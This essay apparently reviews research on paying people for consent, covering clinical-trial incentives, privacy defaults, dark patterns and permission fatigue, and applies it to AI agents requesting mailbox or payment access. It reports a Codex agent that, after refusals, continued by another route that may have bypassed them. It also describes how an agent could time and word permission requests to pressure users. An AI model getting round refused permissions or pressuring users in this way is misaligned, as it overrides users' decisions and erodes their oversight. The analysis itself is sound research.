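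Nobody expects people to connect their mailboxes out of altruism, so offers by AI agents don't raise that concern. The survey's broadest definition would also be useless for these offers, because it would cover any reward that changes someone's decision. Meta's discount for programmers who share their data obviously persuades some people to share who otherwise wouldn't, but that doesn't spoil their consent any more than a sale spoils a shopper's.

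### Emanuel's four conditions

Ezekiel Emanuel, an American bioethicist, set a much stricter standard. He considers an inducement undue only if it offers something the recipient wants, is excessive, leads them to judge badly, and through that bad judgement leads them to run a serious risk of harm. Someone offered an absurd sum to sit in a comfortable chair for an hour might stop thinking altogether, but the offer isn't undue because sitting there carries no serious risk. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* concludes that the condition about serious risk is "doing all the ethical work", and that the wrong lies in luring people into research that is too dangerous.

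Emanuel used this condition to argue that undue inducement, a worry he called "nonsense on stilts", can't happen in properly reviewed research. An ethics board may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised its risks and the value of the knowledge or the benefit to participants, not counting payment, outweighs the risks that remain. A sensible person could therefore join an approved study without pay, and adding money can't make that choice unreasonable. If a board approves a dangerous study, the review has failed, and paying the volunteers less would not make them any safer.

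Largent and Fernandez Lynch (2017), in *Paying Research Participants*, accept most of this. They imagine offering a neighbour money to clear snow from a drive. If it would be reasonable for her to do it free, it is still reasonable for $1,000. But if she has a heart condition that makes shovelling deadly, a large offer could lead her into a terrible decision. Review boards are good at excluding people with known medical risks, but they judge a study for a typical participant and can't foresee everyone's circumstances. A concert pianist might join a study that carries a small risk of numb fingers, or a devout Jehovah's Witness might join one that requires a blood transfusion. A volunteer might also hide a history of cancer to join a study that excludes cancer patients for their own protection.

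Largent and Fernandez Lynch also widened Emanuel's definition to cover harm to others. Their example is a man who secretly joins two weight-loss studies at once. He runs no extra risk himself and earns more money, but he ruins the researchers' data.

### Requests that no board reviews

Emanuel's definition applies well enough to AI agents, but his reassuring conclusion does not, because no independent committee examines a mailbox connection before an agent proposes it. The developer decides what to ask for, judges the risk, sets the reward and may profit when users agree. A conscientious developer could set up its own review, but the reviewers would have less information than an ethics board, which can read in a trial protocol what will happen to the participants. A standing permission covers actions that nobody has planned yet, as Matt Robb discovered when Muse gave out his address.

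The exceptions that Largent and Fernandez Lynch found would also be more common among agent users than among trial volunteers. Doctors know a lot about which people react badly to a drug, but mailboxes vary widely and no developer knows in advance what is in them. The same connection might expose one person's shopping receipts, a lawyer's letters from clients, or the new address of a woman who has left a violent husband. The harm to others has a parallel too, because the user's friends and relatives bear some of the risk when an agent reads their messages, but only the user gets the free month.

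We can still use Emanuel's argument to assess a single request by asking whether this user could reasonably grant the access without a reward. If an agent wants to read a few airline receipts and then forget them, most people could, and offering a free month or even a free year doesn't make it a worse decision. *Ethics of Buying DNA*, which considers paying people for their genetic and personal data, likewise treats undue inducement as a concern only when the risks are more than trivial. If the agent wants standing permission to read and send anything, many careful people would refuse without a reward. In that case, the reward may compensate the user for a risk they have weighed, or it may have kept them from weighing it.

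It is hard to tell from one person's decision whether a reward has clouded their judgement. Soldiers and firefighters accept danger partly for the pay, and few people would say their pay has clouded their judgement. Largent and Fernandez Lynch admit that there is often no clear answer about an individual, because nobody else knows exactly how that person weighs money against risk. Researchers can learn more by comparing groups.

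### The pay-by-risk test

Suppose that researchers offer people different sums at random to join a study, and ask each person how risky it seems. The more risk people see, the fewer of them should agree. If money simply gives them another reason to join, risk should put them off as much at $500 as at $0. If money blinds them, risk should put them off less as the pay rises. Statisticians call this an interaction between pay and risk, and they can estimate it with a logistic regression:

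log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Pay + c × Risk + d × (Pay × Risk)

Here p is the probability that a person agrees, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The logarithm means that a change in pay or risk multiplies the odds by some factor, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The other terms work as follows:

- a is the log odds of agreeing for someone who gets no pay and sees no risk.
- b is the effect of one more unit of pay on someone who sees no risk. A positive b means that money attracts people, which is true of any successful incentive.
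- c is the effect of one more point of perceived risk on someone who gets no pay. It is normally negative.
- d is the amount by which each unit of pay changes the effect of risk. At any level of pay, one more point of risk changes the log odds by c + d × Pay.

If c is −0.7 and d is 0, each point of risk roughly halves the odds of agreeing, however much people are paid. If d is 0.35 instead, the effect of risk shrinks to −0.35 at one unit of pay and disappears at two, so risk no longer affects whether the highest-paid people agree. A positive d is the sign of undue inducement. Researchers usually report d as an odds ratio, which is 1 when pay doesn't change the effect of risk and above 1 when pay weakens it.

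The test can miss distortion when a large reward makes a study look safer than it is. People will then report a low risk and act quite consistently on it, so their decisions will look careful in the regression. Researchers therefore also need to check whether pay changes the perceived risk.

### Hypothetical and real payments

In 2004, Scott Halpern, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues studied this question by asking patients whether they would join a hypothetical trial. In a passage that Wertheimer quotes, they defined payment as undue if it changes how patients decide, so that they "do not appropriately consider the risks of participating". They found no sign that payment had this effect. But answers about hypothetical payments and risks are weak evidence of what people would do with real ones.

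In 2021, Halpern's team reported on two experiments that offered patients money to join real clinical trials. One trial tested ways to help people with depression stop smoking. The team randomly offered 654 patients $0, $200 or $500 to take part, and 22, 36 and 47 per cent agreed. The other trial tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The team offered 642 patients $0, $100 or $300, and money made no clear difference, with 45, 48 and 43 per cent agreeing. Physician's Weekly reports both results.

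A small study can easily miss an interaction that exists, so Halpern's team chose an odds ratio of 2.0 in advance as the smallest interaction it would count as undue inducement. The data from both trials ruled out an interaction that large. The upper ends of the confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data, were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial. Pay also didn't significantly change how risky patients thought the trials were, how well they understood them, or how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent forms.

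Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, objected that statistics can't decide how much distortion is acceptable. In their example, 40 per cent of unpaid patients agree if they see little risk and 25 per cent if they see a lot, so risk halves the odds of agreeing, from 0.67 to 0.33. If 40 per cent of paid patients agree however much risk they see, the interaction is exactly 2.0 and counts as undue. But if the 25 per cent had been 26, the interaction would have been about 1.9 and Halpern's team would have accepted it, even though the paid patients ignored the risk just as completely. The team reported that it could have tightened the margin to 1.6 in one trial and 1.8 in the other. Those figures are hard to reconcile with confidence intervals that end at 1.15 and 0.99, unless the two use different scales.

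A bigger limitation is that the trials weren't very risky. Nearly half of the patients in the smoking trial thought it carried some risk, compared with fewer than a tenth in the walking trial. Payment can hardly make people less sensitive to a risk they don't see, so the walking trial provides little evidence about undue inducement. The smoking trial provides much better evidence, but only for modest risks and payments up to $500.

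The same regression, with income in place of risk, can show whether money mainly influences poorer people. The 2021 trials found no evidence of this, and in the 2004 vignettes larger payments had more effect on wealthier patients. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. These findings do not show whether a payment is fair to those who accept it.

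### Payment as a warning

People may even become more careful when someone offers them a lot of money, because they wonder why it takes so much to recruit them. Cryder, London and colleagues tested this in three online experiments in *Informative inducement* (2010). In one, people believed they were considering a real study that involved either a blood sample or magnetic stimulation of the brain, for $25, $100 or $1,000. The $1,000 offer made them keener to take part, but they also rated the procedure as riskier and spent longer reading about its risks.

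Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking 'crowd out' risk-information processing?*, added a group with no incentive and a test of what people had learned. They invited 275 people, mostly students at London universities, to be screened for a trial of a memory-enhancing pill called Modagil. The pill didn't exist, but its list of side effects came mostly from a real drug. Participants would get their travel expenses plus nothing, £25 or £1,000. The proportions willing to take the pill were 67, 79 and 84 per cent respectively, and only £1,000 had a statistically significant effect. Pay made no significant difference to how risky people thought the pill was or how much they knew about its side effects.

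The reading times differed more. People spent an average of 38 seconds on the page about the pill if they were offered no incentive, 67 seconds for £25 and 304 seconds for £1,000. Other participants had to memorise a five-digit number, which was meant to imitate having other things on their minds. Their average fell as the incentive rose, from 133 seconds with no incentive to 61 for £25 and 49 for £1,000. This reversal would matter a great deal for AI agents, because people usually grant permissions while trying to do something else. But according to the description of the procedure, participants saw the number only after they had left the page about the pill. If that is right, the two groups without an incentive read the page under identical conditions, yet one took more than three times as long. With fewer than 60 people in each group, a few who left the page open could explain much of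 the difference. The results on knowledge are more reliable, although most people scored fairly well, which may have left little room for differences.

A large reward for a permission could serve as a similar warning. A programmer who sees Meta's steep discount may well conclude that the data is valuable and stop to think about why. A free month is unlikely to prompt this, since software companies give them away for all sorts of reasons. The developer also sets the size of the reward and can keep it too small to arouse suspicion. Ethics boards worry most about large payments, but when the reward is for a permission, the danger may be harder to notice if the reward is small.

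### Paying people to eat insects

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) separates two claims in the worry about undue inducement. The first is that higher pay leads people to inform themselves in a one-sided way. The second is that this harms them, so that some transactions are acceptable at low pay but not at high pay. The case for capping payments depends on the second claim, which could be false even if the first is true.

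To test both, Ambuehl needed something unpleasant that people knew little about, and chose eating whole insects, such as mealworms, silkworm pupae and mole crickets. He randomly offered 671 American students either $3 or $30. They all knew both sums and that chance had decided which they would get, so they couldn't treat the amount as a sign of how disgusting the insects were. Before deciding, 400 of the students chose between two videos, one on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The larger payment raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81 to 89 per cent.

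The larger payment raised acceptance from 38 to 71 per cent among students who could choose a video, and from 36 to 59 per cent among those who had no videos. The videos seem to have affected decisions, although the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

Ambuehl then handed out the insects. Students had to look at and touch them, and couldn't avoid smelling them, before stating the least money they would now accept to eat them. If a student had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45, the earlier decision was a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. With the larger payment, students could find the insects worse than expected and still think the money was enough. Five students, all in the $30 group, refused to eat an insect when the time came and paid a $20 penalty. This is weak evidence of regret at high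 pay, since more people in that group had agreed to eat insects.

The payment might also have influenced the prices that students stated after seeing the insects. When Ambuehl adjusted for this, the larger payment increased losses as well as gains. He therefore calculated how much a regulator would have to care about losses to favour a cap. Let α be the weight on losses and 1 − α the weight on gains. In the main analysis, the $3 offer was acceptable only if α was below about 0.18, and the $30 offer was unacceptable only if α was above about 0.92. No α satisfies both conditions, so no regulator would allow $3 and ban $30. A regulator with α above about 0.92 should ban paid insect-eating altogether, because people also make mistakes at $3 and gain very little in return. The adjusted figures led to the same conclusion.

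### Why one-sided information can be rational

Ambuehl showed that a perfectly rational person offered $30 would also tend to choose the encouraging video, even though the choice looks like self-deception. His second experiment shows why. Participants started with €110 and were offered between €20 and €80 to take a 50 per cent risk of losing €100. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisors. The Bold Advisor always recommended the gamble when it was safe, and half the time when it wasn't. The Cautious Advisor always recommended against the gamble when a loss was coming, and half the time when it was safe.

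In the version where participants kept the payment even if they lost the €100, following the Bold Advisor would lose €10 on average with a payment of €20, while following the Cautious Advisor would gain €5. With a payment of €80, following the Bold Advisor would gain €35 on average and following the Cautious Advisor would gain €20. It makes sense to consult someone who is quick to warn when the pay is low, because accepting a bad gamble is then the more expensive mistake, but at high pay it is more expensive to miss a good gamble.

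As the payment rose from €30 or less to €70 or more, the share of the 58 students in this experiment who chose the Bold Advisor also rose, from 30 to 47 per cent. At high pay, the students overestimated their chance of success, putting it at 57 per cent on average when it should have been 50. But the share of bad decisions rose only slightly, and the gains grew much more than the losses.

To establish undue inducement, a study of a permission screen would have to show that users offered an incentive made worse decisions, not just that they behaved differently. If an agent offers a free month and users then read more about the benefits of connecting a mailbox and less about the risks, they may be choosing sensibly what to read.

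### Rewards that people can't resist

A person may see a risk clearly and still feel unable to turn the money down. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) accept that large payments don't distort how people see risk, but argue that bioethicists have neglected the problem of money that is too hard to refuse. Their example is a person who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but reluctantly enrols for the money. If that person looks back on how they came to agree and no longer recognises the decision as their own, Al and colleagues think it was not voluntary. Until there is better evidence, they would limit incentives to about €100 on top of expenses and compensation for people's time.

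It is hard to distinguish an irresistible reward from a very good reason to agree. Many people dislike their employer and work there for the money. Al and colleagues reply that medical research needs a higher standard than work, because it involves people's bodies and depends on public trust. The argument about bodies doesn't apply to a mailbox, though someone's private letters may matter to them nearly as much. What the reward has to overcome also matters. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* (London, Borasky and Bhan, 2012) argues that fears about autonomy are misplaced when an incentive helps people past an economic obstacle or a lack of motivation. A user who has meant for months to connect a calendar loses nothing by accepting a free month to do it. But a user who has always refused to let Meta read their messages, and gives in because they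 can't afford the alternative, is closer to the reluctant volunteer.

Al and colleagues suggest looking for higher rates of regret and dropout among people who were paid more. A developer could likewise compare how many users disconnect their mailboxes after connecting them with and without a reward. But the comparison would be misleading if users couldn't find the setting to disconnect, and most of the permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed offered no clear way to revoke access.

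### Delayed harms that are hard to picture

Wertheimer thought that undue inducement consists mainly of tunnel vision, in which people see only the gain, and myopia, in which they give too much weight to the near future. Offering a reward for a permission makes both likely, because the free month starts today, while any harm from the mailbox connection will probably come later.

Ambuehl tested the effect of delay in a further experiment with 348 people. In one version, they got the payment immediately, but any loss came three months later. In others, the risk of a loss varied from 20 to 80 per cent. Some versions led to more mistakes, but the mistakes didn't depend strongly on the size of the payment, and there was still no case for a cap. This experiment is the closest evidence to what happens when someone grants a permission, and its results are fairly reassuring about delay alone. But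 the participants knew how much they could lose, how likely the loss was and when it would happen, while someone who connects a mailbox knows none of this. The harm may be a convincing scam two years later, built on a detail from an old email, and the victim may never link it to the permission.

The pay-by-risk test would work poorly in such cases. If nearly all users think that connecting a mailbox is harmless, the results will resemble those of the walking trial, where participants reacted so little to risk that money could hardly weaken their reaction. The regression would show no undue inducement, and that could be correct, because people might grant the permission with just as little understanding if there were no reward. Their consent would still be poorly informed, and removing the free month would not improve it. They would need a better explanation of what the agent can see.

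Ambuehl's method of measuring mistakes is equally hard to copy because it relied on letting people handle the insects. The nearest equivalent might be to show users a few messages the agent can now read, such as a bank statement and a doctor's letter, and ask whether they would still trade access for the reward.

Making a reward depend on continued participation raises a problem that carries over more directly from research to AI agents. In the survey by Largent and colleagues, 84 per cent of respondents worried that a bonus for completing a study could compromise a participant's right to withdraw. Official guidance that Wertheimer quotes also warns against making the entire payment depend on completion. A developer would create the same pressure to stay if it offered a free year of an AI agent, then cancelled it or charged for the months already used as soon as the user disconnected the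 mailbox. Meta's discount for programmers is better in this respect because it applies to each use, so people who stop sharing pay the standard price only from then on. A developer that wants to offer a free month can let users keep it even if they disconnect the next day.

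## How far do small rewards, defaults and repeated prompts change what people allow?

Companies that want access to a user's mailbox are more likely to offer a small reward, set the default in their own favour or ask repeatedly than to pay thousands of dollars. Psychologists and economists have tested all three methods, mostly on cookies, email addresses and shopping records, and only recently on AI agents. Their experiments generally don't vary both the payment and the risk, so they show how much people's answers change but not whether a reward made anyone misjudge a danger.

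### Pizza for a friend's email address

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on small rewards, which was part of a project that distributed Bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by entering addresses that didn't work, and the share who did so was much lower among those offered pizza.

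The choice was real and involved real people's details. The pizza was an attached reward because sharing an email address didn't require it. The friends had no more say than people whose messages are in a mailbox that a user opens to an agent.

Convenience had much the same effect as food. The students also chose a digital wallet, and the wallets differed in how far they exposed transactions to companies, the public or the government. Athey and colleagues listed the wallets in random order, and the small effort of looking past the first options changed which one students chose, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up privacy, and telling them more about the trade-offs didn't make their choices match their preferences.

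The standard example of the privacy paradox is people who say they value privacy and then trade it for a snack. One explanation is that they never valued it much, since it is easy to say so in a survey. Another, proposed in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) on the basis of an online field experiment, is that people don't know how large the risk is. The second explanation fits mailbox connections well, because the possible harms are so hard to picture that even a small reward can seem to outweigh them.

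### Two dollars, seen from either side

If people had a fixed price for their privacy, the wording of a company's offer wouldn't matter. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* with 349 women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh. In return for completing a short survey, each woman chose between two real gift cards, a $10 card that kept her purchases anonymous and a $12 card that linked them to her name.

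Some shoppers received one of the cards first and could then swap it for the other. Others simply chose from a sheet describing both.

| How the shopper met the choice | Share ending up with the $10 anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Received the $10 anonymous card and could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose from a sheet that listed the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Chose from a sheet that listed the $12 card first | 26.7% |
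| Received the $12 identified card and could swap | 9.7% |

Standard economics predicts the same figure in every row. Let u(w, p) be how well off a person is with wealth w and privacy p. A shopper should take the $12 card if u(w + 12, low) is greater than u(w + 10, high), whichever card she is holding. Yet shoppers who started with anonymity were five times as likely to refuse $2 for their data as the others were to give up $2 to protect it. With 60 to 80 shoppers in each group, chance can't plausibly explain that gap, although the difference between the two sheets was only marginally significant. The shoppers were also paying attention, because when Acquisti and colleagues offered a fifth group a $12 card that was also anonymous, 95.7 per cent took it.

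The stakes were low, and a shopper could always use the identified card for groceries. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023) studied a more personal kind of data by asking people to put a price on their Facebook data. They valued it 22 per cent less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in, and 37 per cent less when the prices on offer ran from $0 to $50 than when they ran from $50 to $100.

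On Meta's price list for programmers, the tier on which Meta doesn't train on customers' data is called Standard, so the cheaper tier looks like a discount for giving up privacy. Meta could have kept the same prices but called the cheaper tier Standard and presented the other as an extra charge for privacy. The gift card results suggest that fewer programmers would then have chosen privacy. For the same reason, the share of programmers who accept the discount is a poor measure of how much they value their data.

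### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three mechanisms, which it calls ease, endorsement and endowment. An example of a default is an agent's settings page where the developer has already ticked the box for "let the agent read my mail".

- Ease is about effort. Unticking the box means finding the page, reading it and making up one's mind, and a busy user may not bother.
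- Endorsement is an implied recommendation. The user supposes that the developer knows the product and ticked the box because most people are better off that way.
- Endowment concerns the reference point. The user treats the ticked box as what they already have, so unticking it feels like losing a feature. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains.

Effort can't explain much of the gift card result, because both bins of cards were within arm's reach. The shoppers who kept their first card were probably reluctant to lose it, though some may have thought the researchers were recommending it.

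Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets on defaults, with 73,675 participants, from both field experiments and hypothetical choices. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a decision, in which the option applies unless people refuse it, with an opt-in version. The pooled effect was d = 0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out defaults raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average.

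The effect varied widely around that average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite of the intended effect in two. They worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. A pre-ticked box in a consumer app from a company people trust is therefore close to the conditions in which defaults work best.

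A pooled estimate can also be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this using trim-and-fill, which tests whether results scatter evenly around the average and adds the studies that seem to be missing. It added eight studies, which raised the estimate to 0.80. But they advised caution because their check for lopsided results is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

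A 2022 dispute showed how much estimates of nudging's effect depend on statistical method. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of defaults and other nudges, such as reminders and clearer labels. They found an average effect of about 0.43 and acknowledged moderate publication bias. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged over several statistical models of how journals select results, and the estimate fell to 0.04, which is practically nothing. The effects still varied widely, so some nudges may well work. The reanalysis was inconclusive for the group of techniques that includes defaults. The dispute is a good reason to distrust any single average for nudges, but a weaker reason to doubt that a ticked box matters on a permission screen, because researchers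 can measure that effect directly.

How much time people have to decide seems to affect whether a default works. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and a pooled analysis that added four pilot studies. Defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, but their advantage was trivial or absent when people had longer. If an AI travel agent asks for standing payment permission minutes before a fare expires, a preselected "yes" would have the most influence. Asking the same question the evening before would weaken the default.

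### Hiding the way to say no

Manipulative design goes further than defaults by putting obstacles in front of the alternative. The most cited test of its effects is *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by Jamie Luguri and the law professor Lior Strahilevitz. They told a large sample of American adults that they had been signed up for an identity theft protection plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee, and asked whether they wanted to keep it. When people could simply accept or decline, 11 per cent accepted. Under mild pressure, such as a button marked "recommended" and an extra screen for people who tried to decline, 26 per cent accepted. Aggressive pressure, which included several screens of warnings that people had to wait through, raised acceptance to 42 per cent.

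Nobody paid for the plan, but the participants had reason to think they would, so their choice was somewhere between real and hypothetical. The aggressive version also made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance with little backlash, so a company that wants to keep its customers has more reason to use it.

Cookie banners provide evidence from choices with real consequences. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined the banners of 680 British websites and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal requirements based on European law. In their field experiment with 40 people, moving the opt-out button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

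A much larger experiment found smaller effects than the forty-person study. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, recruited Americans to install a browser extension that showed them one of six cookie banners at random as they visited thousands of websites. It then applied their choices where technically possible. When the banner showed every option plainly, people accepted all cookies on 65 per cent of the sites the researchers assigned and 61 per cent of the sites they chose themselves. Hiding "reject all" behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on assigned sites and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. Cosmetic changes had much less effect. Putting "accept all" at the top of the list raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons had little or no effect.

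Many people closed the cookie banner without choosing anything, so the default applied, and most of them probably didn't know what it was. Farronato and colleagues found that 52.2 per cent of participants believed closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, when on most American websites it means accepting them.

By comparison, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of European cookie notices, estimates that fewer than 0.1 per cent of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites left tracking off by default and asked about each purpose separately. European law, in the study's interpretation, requires both. The two studies covered different people, sites and questions, so the gap between their acceptance rates doesn't measure the effect of design, but preferences alone seem unlikely to explain it.

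For an AI agent, the colour of the "always allow" button probably matters little. It matters much more whether "not now" appears beside it and what the agent does if the user closes the window.

### Prompts that people stop reading

A permission prompt that appears fifty times a day can lose its effect in two ways. One is habituation, in which the user gradually stops noticing the prompt because it keeps recurring without consequence. The other is approval fatigue, in which a user who still notices the prompt grows weary of it and approves it because reading it is tedious. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments as evidence that people stop paying attention to repeated security warnings. They also cite a figure Anthropic published in 2026, that users approve 93 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its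 coding agent.

These are real decisions, but the 93 per cent does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it to open files and run tests, so a careful user might approve nearly everything too. To find out whether people are still reading, researchers have to include requests that deserve a refusal. Ting Yan did so in a 2026 experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, partly because people set most of them to "ask", so they were still prompted to decide. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a human had explicitly approved them.

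In the cookie experiment, half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes during a week of ordinary browsing, and the other half at most once an hour. The frequency had no significant effect on what they chose, which is evidence against the idea that more prompts always mean more consent. Years of cookie banners may already have worn everyone down, or a week may be too short to show an effect. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, notes that many European users report banner fatigue, but people can be tired of banners without answering them differently.

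Even if prompts don't change people's answers, they take up time. Participants in the cookie experiment spent about seven seconds on a plain banner. Farronato and colleagues calculated that if every site had one, the lost time would be worth about $4 per user each week. They estimated that a single choice in the browser's settings would leave people better off than the best-designed banner on every site, and 62.4 per cent of participants said they would prefer the browser setting.

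That is a serious argument for standing permissions, but it depends on the decisions being alike. Tracking cookies are much the same from one website to the next, and a person who accepts them once will probably accept them again. But an agent with a standing permission may use it to look up an appointment one day and to give a stranger a home address the next, as Matt Robb's did.

### What programmers say they do

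Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, most of whom had used AI assistants for at least six months. The findings rely on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. These volunteers are also among the best-informed users of agents.

Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. Yet 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions when asked about their attention in general, so the true rate of careful reading may be lower than any of these answers suggests. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of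 a fast assistant. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and did not read anything.

The programmers were sensibly selective about what they checked. About three-quarters said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, but 58.9 per cent said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information. Saying "never" in a survey is easy, though, and these programmers were mostly thinking of tools that write code. The students in Athey's experiment also had privacy preferences, but set them aside when a wallet at the top of the list was easier to choose.

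One interviewee, a programmer, described setting Codex to ask for permission and then refusing several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the programmer was unsure whether that route respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to find another way, for example if it can finish the job without using a confidential file. But users who learn that refusing makes no visible difference have one less reason to read the next request.

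### What people would let an agent share

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 situations, such as booking a trip or preparing a tax return, and decided whether the assistant could share specific data with a specific tool. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". The choices were hypothetical, and no data was shared.

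Participants' willingness to share depended heavily on what the data was for. They chose "always share" 55.6 per cent of the time for entertainment but only 22.2 per cent for finance. Within each area, it also depended on how sensitive the data was. People planning a trip, for example, were fairly relaxed about sharing their calendar but wanted the assistant to ask each time before it opened the folder with their passport scans.

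In five of the 20 situations, the assistant mistakenly asked for data that the task didn't need. The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2 per cent across the 15 situations with correct requests and 25.6 per cent across the five with mistakes. Wu and colleagues conclude that people grow more cautious when they see an agent err. Part of the difference may arise because participants had fewer chances to pick any given answer in five situations than in 15. The refusal figures are more convincing, because the share who never chose "never share" fell from 32 to 21.2 per cent, although having fewer chances should have raised it. This shows that people refuse some unnecessary requests, but not that one mistake makes them warier of the agent's next, legitimate request, which is what a loss of trust would mean.

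Participants still shared a lot of unnecessary data. Before deciding on permissions, they had picked out the data they thought each task required. They shared unnecessary items 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed the task required them, and 38 per cent of the time when they had correctly judged them unnecessary. Wu and colleagues had first asked about privacy to put people on their guard, and every question included a warning that the assistant might ask for too much. Participants had no reward for agreeing, no deadline and no obstacle to refusing. It seems that many people will agree to a request simply because an agent has made it, so a fair test of a free month or a ticked box has to compare its results with that level of agreement rather than with zero.

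### Letting software answer the prompts

Wu and colleagues propose to spare users most of these decisions by predicting them. Their system gives a language model a person's earlier choices and personal details, such as age and attitude to privacy. It adds suggestions based on what similar people chose, then predicts whether the person would allow a new request.

The predictor was right 85.1 per cent of the time. When it answered only the 25.9 per cent of requests where its confidence was highest and left the rest to the user, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, and 69 per cent of those were "always", so a program that approved everything would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Without a record of a person's past choices, the predictor's accuracy was 66.9 per cent, so its value comes mostly from the record. With a person's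 answers to between one and four queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent.

Salerno and colleagues argue that clicking "allow" many times isn't by itself evidence that the user wants the system to keep allowing access, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. The same is true of approvals that a developer obtained by offering a free month or hiding the option to refuse. A predictor trained on such approvals would learn to grant access even when there is no free month or deadline. It would also copy people's mistakes, since Wu and colleagues score predictions on whether they match participants' choices, even when participants shared data the task didn't need.

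For sensitive data, the errors in their test were mostly wrong refusals rather than wrong approvals. The predictor refused 87.5 per cent of the requests for payment details that participants would always have allowed. That is the safer mistake, but a user would still have to answer those prompts by hand. The predictor was more permissive for messages and social apps, where it wrongly approved 23.3 per cent of the requests that participants wanted to refuse permanently.

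## What changes when the request comes from an agent in conversation?

Unlike a cookie banner, which shows everyone the same words and can't answer questions, an AI agent can ask for a permission in its own words while discussing a task the user wants done, and it can keep talking if the user hesitates. Several recent experiments have measured how much a chatbot can obtain from people this way. In most of them, researchers told the chatbot to press, so the results are better evidence of what an agent could do than of what agents do without that instruction.

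### What an agent can do that a fixed prompt can't

In one version of the travel example, the agent asks in the middle of a booking for standing permission to pay. A fixed prompt would appear at checkout and offer "allow" and "deny", but the agent can choose when to ask. The user's first message makes clear that the trip will need a payment, so the agent could ask then, while the user has time to think, or wait until the fare is four minutes from expiring. The user sees only the request and can't tell that the agent could have asked earlier.

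The agent can also draw on what it knows about the user. It may know that the trip is for a sister's wedding, and that the user lost a cheap fare last month by taking too long to approve it. A fixed prompt might include the general claim that standing permission saves time, but the agent can say that it would have saved the user $80 last month. The agent may also know things the user never told it, because watches and headsets can stream heart rate during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) demonstrates that hidden physiological data can change both how people experience a persuasive chat and the chat's immediate direction.

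If the user says they would rather approve each payment, the agent can reply that it will send a receipt every time, or that the user can withdraw the permission later. These answers may be true and helpful, but the user may feel that they need a new reason for each refusal, whereas they could press a "deny" button without explaining why.

The request also comes from an agent that has been helping the user. If it has just spent ten minutes finding a good flight, its offer to "take care of payments from now on" sounds like more help, although authority over future purchases may mainly benefit the developer. The booking is also unfinished, so a user who has picked seats and typed in passport details may have to start again elsewhere if they refuse.

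An app may still show a fixed approval prompt before the permission takes effect, but by then the user has already said yes in the conversation, so the prompt looks like a formality. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, which in this case was one ticket.

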